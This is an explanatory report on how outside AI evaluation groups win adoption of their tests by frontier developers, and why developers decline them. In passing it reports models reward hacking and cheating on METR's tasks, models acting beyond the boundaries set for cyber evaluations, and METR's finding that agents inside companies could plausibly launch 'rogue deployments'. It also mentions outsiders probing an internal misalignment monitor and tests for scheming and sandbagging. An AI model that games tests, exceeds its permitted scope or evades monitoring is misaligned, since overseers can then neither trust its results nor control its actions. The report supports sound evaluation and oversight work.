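# How Outside Safety and Evaluation Projects Get Frontier AI Developers to Adopt Their Work

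## What adoption means and who is involved

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies train them. Before a release, these companies usually test whether the model could break into computer networks, act against the wishes of the people running it, or help someone make a biological weapon. They write many of these tests themselves, and others come from nonprofits, university groups, start-ups and government bodies that study the risks of AI.

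An outside group can test a released model as any customer can, but it needs the company's permission to test an unreleased one and has no vote on the release. Much of the value of outside safety work therefore depends on adoption, meaning that a company training frontier models uses the work. Adoption ranges from running a test once and filing the score away to being willing to hold back a model because of the result.

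### The parties

In this report, a *developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains frontier models. An *outside project* is an organisation that no developer owns or governs and that offers a developer a dataset, benchmark, testing procedure or assessment. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. In early 2023 it was still ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk, and Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave.

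These organisations vary greatly in size. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, far more than a university group with one benchmark and a grant would have. Much of the public record on adoption concerns METR, so that record is a slightly less reliable guide for smaller projects.

Not being owned by a developer is also a fairly low bar for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, asked in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

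Governments run their own testing institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built up its testing team since November 2023 and tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. State institutes can draw on knowledge of national security threats that nonprofits usually cannot get. Even so, the British institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for a test to certify that a system is safe. It presented its work as an independent check on companies' claims and as feedback that helps them improve their safeguards.

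The companies also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The Forum publishes reports on practices that its members use or are considering. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, it wrote that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. An outside project should expect to hear this position in most conversations with a developer.

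### What an outside project hands over

A *dataset* is a collection of items, such as questions, tasks or recorded conversations, that a developer can use largely as it likes. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-4o, it ran some of METR's machine learning engineering tasks, and *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in ten trials. OpenAI chose and ran the tasks itself and, as far as the card shows, used nothing else from METR.

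A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI lists among the outside evaluations of its models.

The same benchmark can produce very different results depending on how someone runs it. The *evaluation protocol* is the full procedure: the tasks, the model's settings and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring and the reporting. METR's "time horizon", for example, is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to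 2025. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% makes the horizons roughly five times shorter for the same models and tasks, so a developer that uses METR's tasks with a different threshold has not really adopted its measurement.

In a starker case, OpenAI's GPT-4o card lists a score of 95% on the company's own research coding interview, where one success in 100 attempts at a problem counted as solving it. The same list includes a score of 19% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench, where the model had a single attempt. Both scores are legitimate, but a reader who overlooks the number of attempts will badly misjudge the gap between them.

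An *assessment* is a judgement about a claim, based on tests, documents and interviews together. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the claim was that the ability of Anthropic's models to speed up AI research posed little danger. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A benchmark score could not have conveyed both conclusions. *Audit* usually implies something stricter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word for rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public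 information.

Developers use this work in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum says these frameworks usually have two stages. Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A *system card* is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. An outside test can appear in several system cards even if it has no role in the company's framework.

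### Five steps of adoption

*Depth of adoption* means how far a developer has taken up a piece of outside work. It has five steps:

1. The developer runs the work internally.
2. It reports the result.
3. It writes the work into its safety framework.
4. It lets the work change a model or a release decision.
5. It commits to repeat the exercise.

These are listed roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer. They need not happen in that order, since an alarming outside finding could delay a release even if no framework mentioned the test.

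**Running the work** is the hardest step to see. A developer can download and run a public benchmark without telling anyone, including the people who wrote it. A statement from the developer that names the test and the model would be convincing evidence. When outsiders carry out the assessment themselves, the equivalent is evidence that the developer gave them access to the model. For example, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs, among others, had received early checkpoints of its model o3 (versions saved before training was complete) as well as the final candidates for launch.

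**Reporting** is easy to see because the result appears in a system card, ideally with enough of the protocol for a reader to interpret it. METR's tasks in the GPT-4o card meet this standard, as do Apollo's scheming tests and METR's autonomy tasks for the model o1, which OpenAI cited in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI says in the submission that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", so a missing result is weak evidence that nobody ran the test.

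A published result is also weak evidence that anyone at the company relied on it. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about developers' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that companies published scores that often looked strong but usually did not explain why those scores indicated safety, above all for biological and cyber threats. If a developer has not stated what score would have worried it, an outsider cannot tell whether the test influenced the company's decisions.

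**Writing the work into the framework** would answer that objection. The evidence is policy text that names the test or the outside assessor and ties a result to an action. Few outside projects can point to such a passage. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* said that METR's time horizon and SecureBio's virology test "supplement" the evaluations OpenAI conducts under its Preparedness Framework. Two of the field's most successful outside measurements were therefore outside the framework itself. A general promise to involve outsiders is weaker evidence than a named test, though it gives a project something to quote in a first conversation.

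Showing that outside work **changed a model or a decision** requires evidence of what the developer had planned, what the outsiders found, and what the developer then did differently. The best-documented candidate in OpenAI's account is gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To learn how dangerous malicious users could make the model, OpenAI trained versions of it for biological and cyber misuse. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and the results. Their recommendations changed the final training procedure for the test, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it rejected the rest.

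That is unusually good documentation. However, the change OpenAI describes was to how it estimated the risk. The reviewers did influence the release decision by improving the estimate behind it, but OpenAI does not identify anything about the model or its release that would have been different without them. For that reason, gpt-oss seems to be a borderline example of this step.

**A commitment to repeat** requires a public promise with a date or a trigger, such as every new model above a certain capability. Repetition alone is encouraging but leaves the developer free to stop. METR examined a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, a section of the February 2026 report, and then the August 2026 report, which is repetition but not a commitment. Transluce has something closer to a plan with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) says the two organisations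 intend to follow a six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with the details still open. Having this intention in writing is useful, but OpenAI could drop it without breaking a promise.

### From 2023 to the end of 2026

The first outside tests of frontier models are the clearest example of a lapse. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC early access to several versions of the model. ARC tested whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities), and it did not test the final version, which had a longer context and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and tests of the final version. ARC's team also tested Anthropic's Claude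 2 in the first half of 2023, before its release.

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman checked the public record and published *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. He found that METR appeared to have had no special access since those two models, though many people in AI safety had assumed that these arrangements continued. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, he listed outside evaluation before release as "Currently nothing". The only recent pre-release access he identified was to Google DeepMind's Gemini models, which the company had shared with outside groups, apparently including the British institute. Those testers got versions with safety training in place and could not fine-tune them. The developers' frameworks at the time were vague about outside evaluation. Google DeepMind promised in its framework to "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties", and Anthropic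 mentioned external audits only among early thoughts about a future risk level.

Stein-Perlman distinguished external evaluation from red-teaming, so developers' use of outside red-teamers did not count. In red-teaming, several subject experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. In an external evaluation, specialists bring a standardised set of tests that may have taken them 10,000 hours to develop. His survey covered only tests for dangerous capabilities and relied on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements. It remains the best single snapshot of how little adoption there was a year after GPT-4.

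OpenAI's practice then changed fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models, and by the time of GPT-5 in 2025, outside groups were testing for long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking before release. In November 2025 OpenAI described outside testing as a regular practice since the launch of GPT-4, consisting of independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts. The starting date is accurate, but OpenAI's account omits the gap that Stein-Perlman had found after it. Because access can lapse in this way, a project that has tested one model for a developer should not assume it will get to test the next.

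Another complaint was about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that, until recently, outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. By then, a company's own staff may have been using the model for a long time, and some of the worst risks could arise during that period.

In autumn 2026 evaluators began to work inside two developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and a month later OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's version was much narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had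 promised in September. Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

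## Why developers decline or ignore outside evaluations

Outside evaluations usually happen because a developer invites or pays for them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that the company controls the terms either way. It can also decline or ignore a proposal without giving a reason. The reason matters to the project because different reasons call for different remedies. For example, shortening a test does not address a company's fear of bad publicity, and a confidentiality agreement is no help if nobody there would use the result.

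Developers decline or ignore outside evaluations for four kinds of reasons. The result may not inform any decision the company faces. The work may take staff time and computing or delay a release. It could also lead to bad publicity, legal liability or leaked secrets. Finally, the company may doubt the quality of the test or the motives of the people offering it. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and a company can politely express any of them by saying "we don't have time right now."

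### Fit

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States whether benchmarks informed their decisions (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and some had decided against using benchmarks at all. Everyone found benchmarks useful for comparing models, such as checking whether a new version had improved on the last one. In academic research that was often enough, since a higher score could justify a paper. People in products and policy needed to know whether a model was good enough to use, and public benchmarks rarely showed this. One scientist who built safety tests could not use public ones because their company defined safety by its own policy.

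Bad scores influenced teams more than good ones. A drop in score could send a team back to look for a mistake, but a high score alone did not get a model released. One research engineer called a very bad score a "hammer blow" that could end a project, though a software developer had never seen anyone launch a model, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A safety test is therefore probably more likely to be adopted if it can show that a new version has become worse at something the company already cares about.

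To explain the pattern, Hardy and colleagues used a standard theory in which adopting a new technology depends on four conditions: people expect it to do its job, they expect it to be easy to use, they feel that others want them to use it, and they have the infrastructure for it. Public benchmarks generally met the last three. They fell short on the first among people in products and policy, who did not think a score gave them enough information. If this is right, a project that makes a benchmark easier to install may be improving something that was already adequate. However, the interviews date from September 2024, when many popular benchmarks were lists of questions. Tests in which a model works for hours with tools are much harder to set up, so ease of use probably matters more now.

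Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap in *Between Rigor and Reality* by interviewing five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, when four of the five worked in industry. The industry participants said that safety evaluations informed important decisions, but that they did not use published benchmarks for this, despite having built benchmarks themselves. They relied on red-teaming, records of what users did, and user feedback, all of which they could keep adapting.

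The authors often did not know whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any developer had used it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. When authors hear nothing from developers, they can stop updating their tests, which then fit developers' needs even less.

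Outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be a better fit for developers than evaluations of the subjects these participants worked on, because a company with a safety framework has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as particularly valuable for models near such a threshold, and in specialised or classified areas where a developer may lack the data or expertise. A test does not inform the threshold decision if it measures a risk that is far below the threshold or that the framework does not cover.

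To find out whether fit is the obstacle, a project can ask someone at the developer what they would do with a high score, and what they would do with a low one, if they already had the result for free and in confidence. Cost and publicity are not obstacles in this scenario, so if the answer is "nothing", the test does not fit. A vague answer such as "it would be interesting to see" should count as "nothing" until the person can name a decision and who makes it.

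### Cost

When a developer already tests for a risk with its own materials, it is harder to tell why it doesn't use an outside test. The test may measure the wrong thing, or the company may be unable to use it in its current form. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two cases. It draws on interviews with 12 practitioners, half of them at large technology companies, who checked AI systems for output that demeans or stereotypes social groups. Some public tests were not useful to them. Others looked useful, but data licences, security rules or a lack of time to search for tests prevented the practitioners from using them.

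One research engineer's team could not use certain datasets under company rules, so it made its own versions. Another participant's company wanted a short list of cases that a system must pass before deployment, but it was unclear how to derive one from a large benchmark. If a developer rebuilds a project's test in this way, the idea suited the developer but the form in which it was released did not. However, all 12 participants had also rejected tests for not being specific enough to their needs, so removing the practical barriers would not have been enough.

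When an unreleased model is assessed, the main burden on the developer is staff time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, write that the staff occupied by an assessment inside a company can include engineering, security, legal and management. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) names limited internal capacity and leaks as the two key challenges for companies. Computing seems to be less of an obstacle for ordinary benchmarks. Harvey and colleagues' participants regarded the expense of repeated calls to a model as unavoidable, and it rarely stopped them unless they needed results while customers were using the system.

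Release schedules also put pressure on outside evaluations. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers reported getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. Researchers often shared a single access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. A developer can therefore agree to an evaluation without giving the evaluator enough time or access to finish it.

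Cost can also stop a test that a developer wants. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that the company had been asked to build a much harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Building it responsibly would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. When he raised this with one frontier developer, it dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. A project in this position has demand for its work that most others lack, but it needs to settle who will pay before it starts.

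Objections about staff time or money depend on when the project asks and who does the work. A project can ask again a month after the launch, or run the test on the public model at its own expense and offer to go through the results in an hour. If staff then engage, time or money was probably the obstacle. If they will not look at a finished result, the obstacle was something else. A team that responds to an estimate of forty staff hours by asking for ten is also objecting to the time, while a team that does not care about the number probably has a different objection.

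### Exposure

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers report about their own models with what others report. They examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored the reporting from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators.

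Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Among release reports, Google's averaged 1.30, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. Part of the gap between developers and third parties probably comes from how they were compared. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out, whereas the researchers found most of the third-party sources by searching for papers and leaderboards on the subjects being scored. The developers' low average therefore reflects omitted subjects as well as thin detail. The study also did not measure whether developers had run tests they did not report.

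The researchers then interviewed ten people to learn why developers leave things out. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at nonprofits that build models or evaluations, two in academia and one in civil society. One person at a for-profit company said evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy regulation. The same person said they "downplay" bias in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad.

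The record on environmental costs supports this explanation. Reporting on them fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had published such figures before, so a lack of know-how is a poor explanation for the decline. But for the working conditions of labellers and moderators, which only about 8% of developers' release reports covered, interviewees also pointed to a lack of good ways to measure those conditions.

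Fear of bad publicity can also lead a company to test more. Interviewees said that companies evaluate sensitive content heavily because a toxic answer could damage their reputation. A project will therefore find it much easier to persuade a company to use a test that helps the company find an embarrassing problem before its customers do than a test that mainly produces a public score.

Legal risk is harder for an outsider to see. Charnock and colleagues give the example of evaluators who discover that a monitoring system missed unauthorised activity by AI agents, although the company had assured the public that the system worked. A court may be able to demand a written record of that finding, just as a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that never invites evaluators has no such report. As long as outside assessment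 is voluntary, the companies that accept it take on risks that the others avoid, which Charnock and colleagues warn could discourage participation.

Developers also worry that their secrets will leak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

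These worries lead to different objections, so a company's objections help show which worry it has. A company that fears leaks will argue about what the evaluator gets to see, one that fears publicity will argue about what the evaluator may publish, and one that fears liability will argue about what anyone writes down. Earlier system cards are also useful evidence, since a company that has stopped reporting on a subject presumably still knows how to measure it. The most direct check is to ask whether the company would run the test if the result stayed private. This should be a question rather than an offer, because a project that promises secrecy at the start gives up much of what makes outside testing valuable.

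### Trust

Developers have written fairly openly about the quality of outside tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, that methods vary in quality, and that assessors must show they can handle sensitive access before they receive it. Much of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concerns the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through the tasks. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. In one set of cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

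Overestimating a model's capabilities is just as serious an error as underestimating them. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, meaning it had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites this as an example of good practice, which suggests that evaluators earn more trust by finding and publishing their own mistakes than by appearing to make none.

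Such complaints may be more than excuses. A better harness usually makes a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI's request for stronger testing is not an obvious way to get a comfortable result. But stronger testing costs more, and a small project that answers every doubt about quality may end up with a test it can no longer afford to run.

One participant in Harvey and colleagues' study said that a couple of nonsensical rows were enough to make their team question a whole benchmark. Half of the 12 participants were uncomfortable using public benchmarks and datasets under any circumstances, because a model might have seen the answers in training.

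Developers' doubts about evaluators' motives are much harder to document. Most published concerns are instead that evaluators depend too much on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". His remark suggests that some evaluators expect to lose access if they criticize developers openly, but it isn't evidence that a developer has turned anyone away for criticizing it.

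A project can find out whether a developer doubts the quality of its evaluation by asking the developer's staff to check a random sample of items and describe a result they would not believe. Useful objections are specific, such as a wrong answer key or a missing tool, and they should run out as the project fixes them. If new objections keep replacing the resolved ones, the obstacle is probably fit or exposure. A project can look for doubts about its motives by comparing how the developer treats other groups. If the developer accepts a similar test from another group on similar terms, it has no general objection to the test, and the project should ask a contact frankly what the company thinks of the project.

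### Avoiding scrutiny or lacking useful tests

Two common explanations for low uptake are that developers avoid scrutiny and that most published benchmarks are not useful to them. The second fits the evidence better. A company that found a benchmark useful but feared publicity would run it privately without publishing the score. Yet the industry participants in Li and colleagues' study did not use published benchmarks even for internal safety decisions, and most of the product staff whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed wanted other evidence before making an important choice.

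Developers stopped publishing environmental figures they had published before, and an employee described downplaying bias because of politics. Lack of usefulness does not explain either of these, so avoidance is clearly the stronger explanation here.

Some developers will accept uncomfortable findings from outside evaluators on some terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR says involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that the AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, though not to make them very robust. However, the companies volunteered, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer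 can gain reputation from credible scrutiny. Their participation does not show that developers would accept any evaluator who asks.

The interviews are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. The studies by Li, Hardy, Reuel and Harvey and their colleagues include 46 interviews in total, and none names the participants' employers, so readers cannot tell how many participants worked at a frontier developer. Hardy's and Reuel's teams also share three authors. Most of the safety work participants described concerned subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Reuel and colleagues left out reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British institute because those covered other risks. The findings may not carry over to tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where developers have stronger reasons of their own to want the results.

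Hardy et al. and Li et al. both warn that interviewees may want to appear competent, and it is more respectable to say that a benchmark was invalid than to admit that the score would have been embarrassing. The interviews therefore probably understate how much the fear of embarrassing scores matters. Benchmark authors may be tempted to overstate it, because they would rather believe that a company is avoiding their test than that the test is of no use to it.

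Refusals are very hard to study because an unanswered email comes with no explanation, and the people who could give one often cannot talk. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 practitioners, which led to one interview. Many of the people they approached declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns. The people who did talk were probably more likely than average to have had trouble with public tests, which would make the tests look less useful than they are.

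When developers ignore a published benchmark, the reason seems more often to be that it isn't useful to them than that they fear what it would expose. Fear of exposure probably matters more for assessments that need inside access and for subjects on which a company expects to look bad. A project that has published a benchmark and received no reply should therefore first check whether the benchmark is useful to the developer, ideally by finding one person there who can name a decision that the score would change.

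## What an outside project can offer a developer

Developers have far more money, computing power and engineers than a small outside project, so general help with testing is rarely worth their time to arrange. The best offer is usually knowledge or data that the developer hasn't gathered, or a judgement that people wouldn't believe from the developer's own staff.

### Expertise, human data and analysis tools

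According to the Frontier Model Forum, few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. When OpenAI needed questions about how someone might create a biological threat, it wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous biological agents in national security. A developer has to provide fairly little to use outside expertise, mainly access to a model and a staff member who can explain what the company already tests. The project, however, has to keep paying its specialists between engagements, and a developer may hire away an expert it likes.

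A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same test. For one of its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience answer questions about faulty lab procedures, and their median score was 42%. OpenAI organised this human baseline itself, so an outside project has little to offer here unless it can recruit people the developer cannot, or run a more difficult study.

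METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools is a good example of a more difficult study. Software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. A benchmark would not have measured the slowdown, and a survey would have shown a speedup. Such a trial is expensive for the project, which has to recruit people for a long period, but a trial of released tools needs almost nothing from the company that makes them.

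Analysis tools help people work out why a model behaved as it did, for example by searching long records of its actions. These tools usually require much more from the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several outside organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for scheming or deliberate underperformance. A project that cannot get this access can give the tool to the developer's staff, but must then support software it cannot see in use.

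A small team can also analyse the developer's own systems. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had each spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, but OpenAI had to let outsiders probe a system that it relies on for security.

### Held-out tests, second opinions and independence

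A held-out test is a set of questions that a project keeps from the public and from anyone training models, so that a model cannot score well by having seen the answers. A developer can write secret questions too, but outsiders then have to take its word that the training team never used them.

The protection a held-out test gives depends on who runs it. In its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI used 350 held-out virology questions from SecureBio. OpenAI appears to have run them itself, which would mean SecureBio relied on the company to keep the questions out of its training data. If the outside project runs the test, it still has to send its questions to the developer's model. OpenAI says it has therefore offered some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store what they send.

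For the project, most of the work of keeping a held-out test is securing and maintaining it. In two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Models can also cause incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted beyond the boundaries set for cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners.

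Even a secure test becomes less reliable as models improve. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to a July 2026 article in the technology publication eWeek. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. A project that offers a test should therefore budget for replacing it.

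A second opinion on method can take much less work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from a single internal document and called the result relatively lightweight. For another review of an Anthropic report, METR also received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a much larger effort, taking the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews. A small project can reasonably begin by offering to review one document.

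Independence is the only item here that a developer cannot produce itself. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who report their conclusions. This helps the company only if people believe the evaluators, and people have more reason to believe evaluators who are free to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

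A project that stays independent gives up other business with the developer, and it may still not look neutral. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. A project can face this criticism even if it has no financial link to any developer.

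### Matching the offer to a form of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum names three purposes for outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or examining the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. In *robustness* assessments, they examine the developer's safety claims with their own methods, or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal might. *Supplementation* adds expertise or staff to the developer's own testing, usually without judging the developer's claims.

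These purposes require different things from a developer. To rerun a test, outsiders need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often difficult to provide. Reviewing a test's design requires documents but not the model. This kind of review is most useful while the developer can still change the test, but reviewers cannot detect mistakes staff make when running it. Outsiders using their own methods may need only a representative version of the model and existing documentation.

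OpenAI sorts its work with outside evaluators into three forms. In an *independent evaluation*, an outside team uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about a model's abilities. In a *methodology review*, outsiders assess how OpenAI tested a model and interpreted the results. In *expert probing*, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and complete a survey about it.

Expert probing is the least familiar of these. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. The experts worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner much closer to competence, which a fixed list of questions may not reveal.

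The two classifications overlap a good deal, and most offers have a natural place in both:

| What the project offers | Forum's purpose | OpenAI's form | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare expertise | Supplementation | Expert probing | A model to try, sometimes a helpful-only one |
| Human data and baselines | Supplementation | Usually none, since staff use the data in their own tests | Details of the test that needs a baseline |
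| Analysis tools | Robustness | Independent evaluation | Records of the model's actions or reasoning |
| Held-out tests | Robustness | Independent evaluation | An early version of the model and protection for the questions |
| Second opinion on method | Confirmation | Methodology review | Test designs, results and answers to questions |

Independence matters for confirmation and robustness, where outsiders judge the developer's claims, but much less for supplementation. A biologist who helps write test questions doesn't need to be independent of the developer, though the developer should not then present that help as an outside check.

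Demand has probably moved towards confirmation since OpenAI described these forms in 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company now wants outsiders to assess its *safety cases*, the structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts according to their expertise, so a small project can offer to check one claim without judging the whole model.

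### The gpt-oss methodology review

OpenAI and METR both published accounts of the gpt-oss review. Because anyone could continue training the model after its release in 2025, the refusals built into the released version were weak evidence of what a determined group could do with it. OpenAI wanted to know whether such a group could bring the model to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

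Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they made the dangerous versions, which OpenAI did not release. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

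OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this training. It therefore asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. SecureBio also tested the biology version and found that it scored about as well on average as OpenAI's earlier model o3, but nobody outside OpenAI repeated the training.

The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. The first results came from OpenAI's trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. The review took place early enough for the reviewers' advice to affect the experiments on gpt-oss.

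OpenAI limited what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The limits made OpenAI more likely to act on the advice, but they excluded any objection that would take months to resolve.

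METR submitted 17 recommendations to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the results. METR sorted them by type and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all reviewers. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent, and rejected the other three urgent ones.

Some of the most important advice concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA understated models' abilities, OpenAI might wrongly conclude that gpt-oss was below the High level. METR asked for checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely.

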